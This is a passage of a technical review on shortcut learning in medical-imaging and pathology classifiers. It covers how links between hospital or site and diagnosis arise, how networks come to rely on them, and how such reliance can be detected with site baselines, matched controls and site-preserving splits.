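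For most diseases, the effect of adding a dataset depended on the log-ratio, the logarithm of the added dataset's prevalence divided by the original's. Pneumonia had a prevalence of 6.82% in MIMIC-CXR, 4.84% in PadChest and 1.31% in the NIH collection. For a network first trained on MIMIC-CXR, the log-ratio is therefore −0.34 for adding PadChest and −1.65 for adding the NIH images. Worst-group accuracy tended to get worse as the log-ratio became more negative. Adding the NIH collection lowered it in 59% of settings, while adding MIMIC-CXR lowered it in 33%.

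Compton and colleagues summarised this relationship with a regression on the log-ratio, the disease and their interaction, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes. If they fitted it to the same 108 results, its 18 coefficients would produce a correlation of about 0.4 by chance, so the relationship would be weaker than it appears.

The sign of the log-ratio is also a poor measure of the shortcut's strength. Adding the NIH images to MIMIC-CXR produces the same pooled data, and therefore the same link between hospital and disease, as adding MIMIC-CXR to the NIH images. Only the single-hospital network used for comparison differs. A network trained on the NIH images alone is easy to improve on because they include few cases of pneumonia. Compton and colleagues acknowledge that adding a dataset with more disease can help for this reason.

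Accuracy also depends on the threshold for labelling an image positive, which was presumably a predicted probability of 50%. After pooling, the site offset may lower the scores of NIH images, so more of the NIH's positives fall below the threshold and worst-group accuracy drops. A separate threshold for the NIH could recover those patients if the network still ranked them above most NIH patients without the disease. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the networks used hospital identity and that a common threshold can then miss many patients, but it is not good evidence that pooling made the ranking worse within either hospital.

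### Raising the link step by step

*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) varied the link between site and label in digital pathology training data over its full range. A slide image is too large for a network to process at once, so they divided each slide into patches. A foundation model converted each patch into an embedding, and a smaller network called an aggregator combined the embeddings into one prediction for the slide. They trained only the aggregator.

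They measured the link between class and medical centre with Cramér's V:

V = √[χ² / (M × min(classes − 1, centres − 1))]

where χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

M is the number of training slides. The sum runs over every combination of class and centre, and the expected count is the number of slides each combination would have if class and centre were unrelated. V is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible.

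With two classes and two centres of equal size, V is the difference between the positive rates at the two centres. The last column of the table below is a calculation, not a result from the study. It shows how accurate a predictor would be on test data with no link between centre and label if it identified the centre perfectly and combined it with the tissue evidence by Bayes' rule. Using the tissue evidence alone, this predictor would be right 90% of the time.

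| V | Positive rates at the two centres | Ratio of the odds | Accuracy on a test without the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | 1 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% and 37.5% | 2.8 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 75% and 25% | 9 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% and 12.5% | 49 | 84% |
| 1 | 100% and 0% | Infinite | 50% |

Even a predictor that weighs both kinds of evidence correctly becomes less accurate as V rises, with most of the drop between 0.75 and 1. At V = 1, as in the skewed sets of Jabbour and colleagues, the training data contain no exceptions to the link.

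Carretero and colleagues trained at these five values of V and tested at V = 0. They kept the number of training slides fixed, split the slides into training and test sets in five ways, and drew ten random training sets for each setting. The four datasets covered skin tumours, breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes (CAMELYON16), two types of breast cancer, and two types of lung cancer.

They summarised each model's results as the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V (AUCC). Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two classes. In the example above, the ideal predictor would have an AUCC of 83, one that never used the centre would score 90, and one that used only the centre as soon as any link appeared would score 55.

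The table gives the AUCC with an aggregator called ABMIL, and the last column gives the average with another, TransMIL.

| Foundation model | Skin | CAMELYON16 | Breast | Lung | Average | Average with TransMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 88.4 | 79.1 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| KEEP | 82.0 | 54.8 | 85.7 | 83.4 | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Virchow2 | 88.6 | 65.5 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 70.5 |
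| UNI2 | 87.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| H-optimus-1 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Kaiko | 82.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 63.0 | 67.3 | 65.3 |

Carretero and colleagues report that accuracy consistently declined as V rose, although CONCH and KEEP lost little accuracy on breast cancer. Those two models learned from images paired with text, and the other four from images alone. Results also depended on the aggregator, and ABMIL scored 1.18 points higher on average.

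AUCC reflects a model's overall accuracy as well as its reliance on the centre. KEEP's score of 54.8 on CAMELYON16 could result from a steep decline or from low accuracy even when centre and label are not linked. The highest values of V also leave few suitable slides in some datasets. The breast dataset has only 39 slides of the rarer cancer type, with at most 21 from any one centre. At V = 1, all the training slides of that type must come from one centre, after the researchers have set some aside for testing.

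The scores also show the limits of judging a model by its embeddings. On Camelyon patches, Grisi and colleagues found the same median margin, 0.20, for CONCH and Virchow2. CONCH had more patches on which the centre dominated (22.5% compared with 12.9%), yet its AUCC on CAMELYON16 was nearly 14 points higher. The two studies used different images and prediction tasks, and AUCC also rewards accuracy. Still, Grisi and colleagues found the association between higher margins and smaller losses using simple patch classifiers, and it may not hold for every whole-slide classifier.

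### How strong the links were

The studies describe the link between site and label in different ways, so the table compares examples from each by the ratio of the odds at the two sources, which determines the difference between their offsets, and by Cramér's V. Most of these figures are calculated from the published rates. The Ding and Carretero rows assume equal numbers from the two sources, and the Carretero row also assumes classes of equal size.

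| Training data | Positive rates | Ratio of the odds | V | Held fixed | Link in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues, severe cohorts | 9.9% and 0.1% | 110 | 0.22 | Size, hospital shares, overall prevalence | Almost certainly the same |
| Jabbour and colleagues, skewed sets | 100% and 0% | Infinite | 1 | Approximate size | None |
| Ding and colleagues | 50% and 20% | 4 | 0.31 | Sizes, training rates | Varied from α = 0 to 10 |
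| Compton and colleagues, pneumonia in MIMIC-CXR and NIH | 6.8% and 1.3% | 5.5 | 0.12 | Network design, test images | Natural, but groups scored separately |
| Carretero and colleagues, middle setting | 75% and 25% | 9 | 0.5 | Number of slides | None |

The severe cohorts of Zech and colleagues have a low V despite their very large odds ratio. With equal numbers from each hospital and an overall prevalence of 5%, V cannot exceed 0.23, even if all the positives come from one hospital. V is therefore useful for comparing training sets with the same overall prevalence, but comparing it between studies can be misleading.

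Site and label can also be linked in datasets that nobody has deliberately skewed. In the tissue patches that de Jong and colleagues assembled, three of the five centres supplied only some of the cancer types. The Greater Poland Cancer Center, for example, supplied no patches of liver or lung cancer. The published list of centre and cancer type combinations gives a V of about 0.24, and the team's cross-validation kept this link in the test data. Models that were better at predicting the cancer type also tended to be better at identifying the centre, and the team questions whether the models' accuracy would carry over to new centres.

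The link between site and label is usually much weaker in ordinary pooled data than in experiments that make it perfect. Even the original Mount Sinai and NIH data included many exceptions to the link, so a network could reduce its training error by learning to recognize the disease as well as the hospital. A network's performance after training with a perfect link is therefore a poor predictor of its performance after training on ordinary pooled data.

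## Whether networks rely on site more than its predictiveness warrants

A network that uses the hospital to predict pneumonia may be doing only what an ideal predictor would. At the invented Hospitals A and B, with prevalences of 40% and 10%, Bayes' rule makes the log-odds of pneumonia 1.79 higher for an image from Hospital A than for the same image from Hospital B. A network that adds 1.79 uses the hospital as much as the training data warrant, and one that adds 3 relies on it too much. A network can also add the correct 1.79 but learn less about the lungs than it could have, so that the hospital accounts for too much of its predictions.

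Poor performance on new data does not show that a network over-relies on a cue. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a mathematical problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching those values without changing their order affects neither. On stretched problems, the model's R², the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model limited to features that stretching cannot change scored 0.45. The first model had clearly relied on irrelevant information. But Tanaka and colleagues define a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target in training, so an ideal predictor fitted to the same training data would have used it too. Detecting over-reliance requires a task for which the optimal predictor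 is known.

### A task with a known optimum

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built such a task in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* around two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input and learn to use it. When the cue is the hospital, predictivity depends on how much prevalence differs between hospitals, and availability depends on markers, contrast and grain.

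Each example in the task has a label y of +1 or −1, a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. Within a class, both features follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Their means are yμ_s and yμ_c, so a larger μ makes a feature more predictive. The network receives 100 numbers that mix the two features:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and the α values set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Changing α_s alters the shortcut's availability but not its predictivity.

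Because the curves are normal, linear discriminant analysis gives the optimal classifier. Its weights on the shortcut and the core feature are proportional to μ_s − 0.6μ_c and μ_c − 0.6μ_s. If the core feature alone predicts 90% of labels correctly and the shortcut alone predicts 85%, the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the core feature's is about 0.27 to 0.66. If the shortcut's accuracy is 78%, its optimal weight is zero because it adds nothing to what the core feature provides, although it still predicts the label far better than chance. Likewise, an ideal predictor uses the hospital only for the information it adds to the findings.

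Hermann and colleagues tested each trained network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. They scored each network by how closely its decisions followed the shortcut minus how closely they followed the core feature. They then subtracted the optimal classifier's score to get the network's shortcut bias, on a scale from −1 to 1.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the more available feature. Linear models had little of this bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function (such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero) was enough to produce it.

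They found the same pattern in images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square. The two features were the shapes' colours, and the size of each shape determined how available its colour was. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if that colour was less predictive than the square's. A scanner's grain covers the whole radiograph, so site may be highly available for the same reason, although this experiment did not test medical images.

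### The kernel explanation

Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to explain the difference between linear and nonlinear networks. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. In a very wide network, it hardly changes during training, which makes the learned function much easier to analyse.

For a linear network, they proved that the learned function is equally sensitive to small changes in the availability of either feature. The result fits a simple property of least squares: if a feature becomes ten times larger, the model can divide its weight by ten and make the same predictions. A ReLU network with one hidden layer does not have this balance. The direction of its bias is the sign of

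(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂)

where a is a feature's availability. A positive sign means a bias towards the more available feature. If feature 1 is more available, the bias is towards it whenever a₁μ₁ exceeds a₂μ₂. For predictivities of 85% and 90%, the less predictive feature needs to be only about 1.24 times as available.

The formula predicts the direction of the bias but doesn't give a useful estimate of its size. The two sensitivities first differ in their ninth derivatives. The proof also approximates the ReLU kernel and assumes that data vary little within each class. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes the last assumption as risky because real data are scattered. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence than the theory does that the bias can be large.

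### Why an easy cue is learned first

A network can also favour an available cue because of the order in which it learns. Suppose a lung finding always matches the label and a site cue matches it in 90% of training images. Each cue is +1 or −1, but the site cue stands out more, so the network receives it multiplied by 3. The network adds the two weighted cues to get the log-odds, and both weights start at zero.

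Gradient descent is the usual training method. At each step, it changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For cross-entropy, the changes are proportional to

site weight: 3 × (0.9e₁ − 0.1e₂)

finding weight: 0.9e₁ + 0.1e₂

where e₁ is the probability the network gives to the wrong label when the site cue matches the label, and e₂ is the same error for the exceptions. Both errors start at 0.5, so the changes are in a ratio of 1.2 to 0.5. The site weight then multiplies an input of size 3, which makes the site's contribution to the log-odds grow 7.2 times as fast as the finding's.

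The table gives the results of this calculation with a step size of 0.1. The last column shows how the finding's contribution would grow if the images had no site cue.

| Steps | Site's contribution | Finding's contribution | Gradient on the finding | Finding's contribution without a site cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.51 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 1.78 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.95 |
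| 100 | 1.45 | 1.48 | 0.09 | 2.18 |

After ten steps, the error on images where site and label match has fallen from 0.5 to 0.14, mostly because of the site cue. Those images make up 90% of the data, so the gradient on the finding has fallen too. The network misclassifies every exception until shortly before step 100, although it could have classified them all correctly from the finding. Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), and Pezeshki and colleagues later formalised it.

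With more training, the finding's contribution keeps growing slowly and catches up with the site's, which levels off at about 1.1. An ideal predictor would ignore the site here, so the network over-relies on it for a time and then largely corrects itself. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, therefore object that an early preference for simple features does not explain why networks fail to learn better ones later. Developers seldom train indefinitely, which may be part of the answer, but a preference that lasts after long training needs another explanation.

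### Margins and memorized exceptions

Puli and colleagues showed that a linear model can keep favouring a larger input over a more predictive one. They trained the model on 1,000 examples. One input always equalled the label, in both the training and test data. Another, ten times larger, matched the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The other 298 inputs were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its test accuracy stayed below 40%.

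The explanation involves the margin, the log-odds the model gives to the correct label. When a linear model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually approaches the max-margin solution. This solution has the smallest sum of squared weights of any that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

A simplified calculation shows why a model can favor a shortcut over a perfect cue. Relying on the perfect cue takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squared weights is 1. The shortcut is ten times larger, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the sum, but it gives each exception a margin of −1. The model can correct an exception by memorizing its noise, which means adding weights that match its particular pattern of random inputs. If these patterns do not overlap between examples and each has a squared length of 300, raising one exception's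 margin from −1 to 1 adds 2²/300, or about 0.013. With 10 exceptions, the total is about 0.14, far below 1. With more than about 74 exceptions, relying on the perfect cue alone gives a smaller sum.

The noise in a new exception is different, so the memorized weights do not help classify it. In the experiment, the model was right on only about 30% of the test examples where the shortcut was misleading. Puli and colleagues proved that the shortcut can have more influence than the perfect cue even if the model has fewer weights than training examples. The proof requires few exceptions, enough noise inputs and a large enough shortcut.

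Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe a similar imbalance, which they call geometric skew. A model needs smaller weights on the valid features to fit only the few exceptions to the spurious correlation than to fit the whole dataset, so the max-margin solution also uses the spurious feature. Puli and colleagues reply that some weight on a shortcut need not be harmful, and give an example in which such a model still classifies every test case correctly.

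Larger networks can memorise more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities (*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, 2020). Most blond people in the photographs were women. The researchers weighted the training images so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally, which meant that gender no longer helped to predict hair colour in the weighted data. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on the combination it classified worst. Networks large enough to classify every training image correctly had error rates above 60% on their worst combination, which was blond men.

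An ideal predictor for the weighted data would ignore gender, so this result is evidence of over-reliance on it. The weights failed because a large network can bring the loss close to zero on every image, whatever the image's weight. In the linear case, the max-margin solution is the same with or without the weights.

Sagawa and colleagues explain the effect by the number of examples a network has to memorize. A network that uses a clear shortcut has to memorize only the exceptions, while one that uses a noisy core feature has to memorize every example that the noise makes misleading, which may be many more. In their simulation, when 90% of examples followed the shortcut, the worst-group error rose from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for large ones. When only half of the examples followed it, larger models did better on the worst group.

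These arguments may not apply fully to the 2018 pneumonia networks. In the celebrity task, each image has a clear answer. A radiograph often does not settle whether the patient has pneumonia, so even an ideal predictor would use the hospital as evidence. Zech and colleagues also stopped training early, whereas the max-margin result describes the limit of very long training, and Puli and colleagues ran their linear model for 50,000 passes through the data.

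### How a stronger link raises availability

Hermann and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately, but in real data a change in one can alter the other. Lim and colleagues analysed this with the neural tangent kernel. The kernel has a set of directions, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ that sets how quickly the network learns it. Under squared loss, the error in a direction shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t the training time.

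They proved that, in a linear network, directions associated with larger clusters of training examples have larger eigenvalues. Consider a site cue and a lung finding of equal strength, each +1 or −1, and let r be their correlation. If there is no noise, the eigenvalues are

1 + r, for the direction in which site and finding agree

1 − r, for the direction that distinguishes them

If site and finding are uncorrelated, both eigenvalues are 1. If they match in 90% of images, their correlation r is 0.8 and the eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. By the time the error in the first direction has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error in the second is still at 60%. The network therefore learns what site and finding have in common well before it learns which of them to use when they disagree.

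Lim and colleagues measure a cue's availability by how closely it lines up with the directions the network learns fastest. In this example, the site's availability rises from 0.71 when site and label are not linked to 0.91 when they match 90% of the time, and to 1 when they match perfectly. They also measured availability in trained networks and found it was higher when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the label. Widening the prevalence gap between hospitals may therefore make site more available as well as more predictive. An increase in a network's reliance on site does not show how much each change contributed.

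In the example, however, the finding's availability rises by as much as the site's. The stronger link makes the two cues harder to tell apart but does not by itself favour the site. A lasting preference requires the cues to differ in some other way, such as in strength, noise or number of supporting examples.

The same analysis covers fully trained linear networks. Suppose four clusters have means of length 1 at right angles to each other. The two clusters that follow the shortcut each hold 45% of the examples, and the other two each hold 5%. The feature for a large cluster gets 6.5 times the weight of the feature for a small one if the variance within clusters is 1, but only 1.2 times the weight if the variance is 0.01.

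This result bears on a dispute about margins. Puli and colleagues modified the loss in four ways to discourage large margins, and each modification reduced errors on the worst group in three standard datasets. On Waterbirds, which consists of images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the best one raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5%. Lim and colleagues proved that, as one of these modifications becomes very strong, a linear network's decisions approach those of ordinary squared-loss training, which can still depend on the shortcut. They conclude that margins are not the only cause of this dependence.

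The disagreement comes largely from different assumptions about the core cue. In the linear task that Puli and colleagues studied, the core cue predicts the label perfectly, so any use of the shortcut is excessive. Lim and colleagues assume noise within each cluster, and their formula gives the linear fit with the least squared error. The larger weights in that formula therefore do not show that gradient descent itself adds a bias.

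Their evidence from real images is also weaker than their theory. Across five runs on Waterbirds, the shortcut's availability exceeded that of the true label by 0.015, less than the reported uncertainty of 0.045. They had also chosen the shortcut labels by examining the network's predictions. In a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, the background was less available than the true label, yet the network's final predictions followed the background more closely.

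### Pretraining can reverse the preference

A network's starting weights affect which cues it learns easily. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from cats in a dataset where 95% of the cats and only 5% of the dogs were dark. With random starting weights, the network relied mainly on colour. With weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes dogs and cats, it relied more on the animal. The true label was also more available than colour in the pretrained network. The network design and the training images were the same in both cases, so they alone cannot determine which cue a network prefers.

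Hermann and colleagues also report a benefit from pretraining on ImageNet, although the pretrained network remained sensitive to changes in the background. A detector that Jabbour and colleagues first trained on other chest radiographs ignored a subtle blur that was perfectly linked with heart failure. Two of the pathology models that Carretero and colleagues tested lost little accuracy on breast cancer as Cramér's V rose. Networks do not always rely heavily on a source cue, even when it is strong and detectable.

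Pretraining may help only if it teaches features that suit the later task. Zech and colleagues started from weights trained on ordinary photographs, which don't show pneumonia, and their networks still used the hospital to predict it.

### What "preferentially" can mean for hospital data

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that a shortcut can be more predictive than the relevant features in the available data. A network that relies more on the shortcut than on the lungs may then be weighting the two as the data warrant. A network should be said to use the hospital "preferentially" only if it relies on the hospital more than an ideal predictor would, and testing this requires an estimate of how much the ideal predictor would rely on it.

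Such an estimate is difficult even for ordinary photographs. Hermann and colleagues varied how well the background predicted the type of bird, while the bird itself predicted the label 99% of the time. ResNet-18 was far more sensitive to the background than an optimal classifier would be. But that optimum is for a classifier that can identify the bird, whereas the network had only 1,200 images to learn from. If it identified the bird correctly only 80% of the time and the errors were independent, it would do best to follow a background that was right 90% of the time, even though a classifier that always identified the bird would do better to follow the bird.

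Nobody knows how much evidence of pneumonia a radiograph contains. A low AUC within a hospital could mean that the lungs provide little evidence, that the labels are unreliable or that the network has missed visible signs. Only the last is a fault in how the network uses its cues. The close match between the 2018 results and an ideal combination does not show which explanation is correct, because that calculation took the strength of the lung evidence from a trained network.

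When the link between hospital and diagnosis is perfect, like the links in the skewed training sets of Jabbour and colleagues, a network can fit the training data equally well by using the hospital or the lungs. Saying that it "preferentially" uses the hospital can then only mean that training tends to reach that solution.

Two measurements would narrow the question for ordinary pooled data. The first is the size of the network's offset. The offset is too large if, among images the network scores at 20%, fewer than 20% are positive at the high-prevalence hospital and more than 20% are positive at the low-prevalence one. Training on pooled data tends to correct this error. Zech and colleagues did not publish the scores needed to check for it.

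The second question is whether the network used evidence from the lungs less because it could use the hospital. A network trained at a single hospital cannot learn an offset between hospitals, so its AUC within that hospital can be compared with the pooled network's. In the 2018 study, the pooled network did slightly better than the single-hospital network within Mount Sinai and slightly worse within the NIH, so there is little sign that using the hospital made it worse at reading the lungs. However, the pooled network had more training images, which could have hidden a modest loss.

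## Detecting reliance on site in existing datasets

Zech and colleagues could set each hospital's prevalence because they had two large collections to draw from. Most people who examine a model have only the dataset it was trained on, and sometimes only the model's scores. They can still test whether the model relies on the source of its data, although any such test can give misleading results.

### Counting the labels at each source

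The easiest check is to calculate the AUC of the site-only baseline, which requires only the numbers of positive and negative examples from each source.

Altman (2026), in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*, trained detectors for the electrical pattern of a rare heart condition, using electrocardiograms from a German and a Chinese collection. A classifier given only recordings without the condition could tell the two collections apart with an AUC of 0.949. But prevalence was 0.32% in the German collection and 0.16% in the Chinese one, and based on the counts, predicting the condition from the source alone would give an AUC of only 0.58. Altman's final detector reached 0.950 on held-out recordings, so knowledge of the source can explain little of its performance.

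The counts are far more worrying in a depression study by Wong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *CRCC*, which used recordings of brain activity (EEG) from 416 people with major depression and 411 healthy volunteers at seven sites. Sites 0 and 2 supplied 334 volunteers and no patients, while Sites 3, 4 and 6 supplied 296 patients and only five volunteers. Site 1 had 92 patients and 40 volunteers, and Site 5 had 28 patients and 32 volunteers. With these counts, a baseline that predicts diagnosis from site alone has an AUC of 0.97.

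The study's simplest model was a small neural network that received a summary of the signal's strength in different frequency bands. With Site 1 left out of training and participants' eyes open, its balanced accuracy was 0.819, apparently in cross-validation on the other six sites. At Site 1, it was 0.570, where guessing gives 0.5. A rule that called everyone at Sites 3, 4 and 6 depressed and everyone else healthy would score 0.95 on the six training sites, so the 0.819 is no evidence that the network recognised depression.

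Wong and colleagues describe the network's performance on Site 1 as exceptionally high and attribute it to a shortcut. Site 1 recorded its patients in one period and its volunteers in another, so the network could infer the diagnosis from anything that changed between the periods. They support this explanation with plots of the network's features, in which the sites form separate clusters and Site 1's patients lie far from most of the other data. Such plots show that the features contain information about the source, but not that the predictions depend on it. A score of 0.570 is also not very high, so the shortcut explanation fits the cross-validation score better.

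The case also shows that a site's name can describe the source too coarsely. If no recording period at Site 1 included both groups, a baseline given the period would have an AUC of 1 within that site. At Site 5, staff alternated between patients and volunteers under the same conditions, and the simple network did no better than guessing, scoring 0.526 with participants' eyes open and 0.493 with their eyes closed.

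The baseline measures how much a model could gain from the source, not how much it did gain, so it is useful to report the AUC within each source as well. A pooled AUC well above all the within-source AUCs suggests that the model relies on the source. Within-source AUCs can still hide reliance on a department, a scanner or a recording period, and they are very uncertain at sources with few positives.

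### Matching positives with negatives

Matching can test for reliance on several variables at once. For each positive example, the tester picks a negative one with similar values of the variables that might act as shortcuts, such as site. Those variables no longer predict the label in the matched set, so a model that relied on them should rank patients less well there. The test requires only the model's scores and the patients' records, so the model doesn't need retraining.

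In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues applied this test to 23,557 hip radiographs from the Mount Sinai health system, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They recorded five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital variables, including the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order. A neural network could predict each of the 19 variables from the radiograph better than chance, and could identify the scanner model almost perfectly.

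Badgeley and colleagues predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 from hospital variables alone, using those known when the image was taken. The image alone gave an AUC of 0.78, and adding it to the hospital variables did not improve the prediction (P = 0.97). They then kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and used four methods to choose a similar number of images without a fracture as controls. For the matched sets, they scored the dissimilarity of every possible fracture-control pair and repeatedly took the closest remaining control.

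| Test set | Radiographs | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Controls chosen at random | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The random set shows that discarding most of the negatives did not lower the AUC. If the test set had been matched only on age and sex, the detector would have looked sound. The fall to 0.67 is not due only to patient variables, since matching on symptoms also happened to equalise the fracture rates on the two most-used scanners. With everything matched, the 95% interval for the AUC was 0.46 to 0.58, and Badgeley and colleagues concluded that the network had predicted fracture from the associated variables rather than from the bone.

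That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the AUC on a matched set still compares a fracture on one scanner with an intact hip on another. If the network adjusts its score for the scanner, the adjustment adds noise to those comparisons. Suppose the score is the sum of evidence from the bone and a correct offset for the other variables, and both are normally distributed. AUCs of 0.78 before matching and 0.52 after it then imply that the network would rank a fracture above its own matched control about 58% of the time, or 65% at the top of the interval. Anyone who has the scores can remove this noise by comparing each positive only with its own control.

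Badgeley and colleagues also used a weak network. They started with one trained on ordinary photographs, reduced its description of each radiograph to ten numbers, and fitted a simple classifier to those numbers, with 572 fracture images for training. The scanner was the largest source of variation among the radiographs, so the ten numbers were likely to preserve differences between scanners and lose a thin fracture line.

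They repeated the test on a stronger detector that Gale and colleagues had developed using images from emergency patients in Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls. Gale's team had trained it on about twice as many images, with a fracture rate of 12%, and had used a separate network to find the hip joint and crop the image to it. However, the Australian data had fewer variables to match on, so the test was easier to pass.

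A matched test can wrongly suggest reliance when the matching makes the task harder. An urgent order reflects a doctor's suspicion of a fracture, so controls with urgent orders may have old injuries or fragile bones that would cause errors even in a detector that used only signs of fracture. A matched test can also miss reliance on anything that nobody recorded. At Mount Sinai, the department was missing for about a third of the images, and the researchers had to estimate missing values for other variables.

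### Keeping each site on one side of the split

A developer who can retrain the model can also compare its AUC under ordinary cross-validation and under a site-preserving split. In ordinary cross-validation, the developer divides the patients into groups, called folds, and tests each fold with a model trained on the others. Patients from one hospital end up in both training and test data, so an offset learned for that hospital still helps in the test. In a site-preserving split, all of a hospital's patients go into the same fold. A much lower AUC under the site-preserving split suggests that the ordinary result depended on recognising hospitals.

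Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, compared the two kinds of split on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour slides from many institutions. They studied more than 3,000 patients across six types of cancer. Networks could identify the submitting site from a slide with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given the patients' clinical characteristics instead averaged only 0.623, so most of the signal probably came from how the sites prepared and scanned their slides.

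Assigning whole sites to folds at random could put most of the positives in one fold. Howard and colleagues therefore used quadratic programming, a standard optimisation method, to assign the sites to three folds with shares of positives as equal as possible. They then trained networks to predict 58 patient and tumour characteristics under both kinds of split.

| Characteristic | Cancer | AUC, ordinary split | AUC, site-preserving split |
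|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK fusion | Lung (squamous) | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| No progression for three years | Lung (squamous) | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucus-producing type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Across all 58 characteristics, the AUC fell by an average of 0.069 under the site-preserving split. Of the 56 characteristics that the networks could predict under the ordinary split, 51 had a lower AUC under the site-preserving split, and 20 were no longer detectable.

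A site-preserving split also changes how the test slides look, because they all come from laboratories absent from the training data. Unfamiliar stains could lower the AUC of a network that had never relied on site. But predictions of HER2 status in breast cancer and tumour grade in head and neck cancer, which pathologists can see on a slide, were no less accurate when the laboratories were unfamiliar. Unfamiliar stains alone are therefore a poor explanation for the collapse in accuracy for ancestry, which varies widely between hospitals.

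Howard and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in slides from the University of Chicago, the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with an ordinary split wrongly predicted African ancestry at Chicago more often than networks trained without the site. A network that had learned to associate Chicago's slides with African ancestry would make that mistake. The comparison resembles worst-group accuracy because it examines the patients for whom the site is misleading. However, only three of the 20 patients had European ancestry.

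Small numbers also limit the main comparison. Some of the mutations were rare, so an AUC of 0.404, which is worse than guessing, may be partly chance. The optimisation balanced the folds perfectly for 32 of the 58 characteristics and left substantial imbalances for seven, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer sites had contributed. Howard and colleagues add that the method can hide a true biological association if it occurs at only one site. The method can also leave some site effects in place, because two hospitals with the same scanner may fall on opposite sides of the split, and a network can then use an offset learned from one to classify images from the other.

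Each tissue-source code in TCGA belongs to one institution and one cancer type, as *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* points out. Within a single cancer, as in the work of Howard and colleagues, the code identifies only the institution. But when a model has to distinguish cancer types, the code determines the label. No code includes two types, so a developer can't compare types within a code or match controls by code. Splitting the data by code can also leave an institution on both sides if it supplied several cancers, so the developer has to group the codes by institution first.

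The same overlap makes it harder to measure how much site information a network's features contain. *Biased data, biased AI* reports that the features of a network trained on everyday images identified the acquisition site of TCGA slides with 70% accuracy, while those of a network trained to classify TCGA's cancer types did so with more than 86%. Institutions contributed different cancers, so recognising the cancer type narrows down the site. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from features that distinguish cancer types.

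### When no source has both labels

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers combined positive radiographs from one repository with negative ones from another. Each source then has only one label, so a site-only baseline has an AUC of 1. Developers can't calculate an AUC within a source or match positive and negative patients there, and holding out one source leaves only one label for training. The remaining options are to test the model on data from elsewhere and to examine what drives its predictions.

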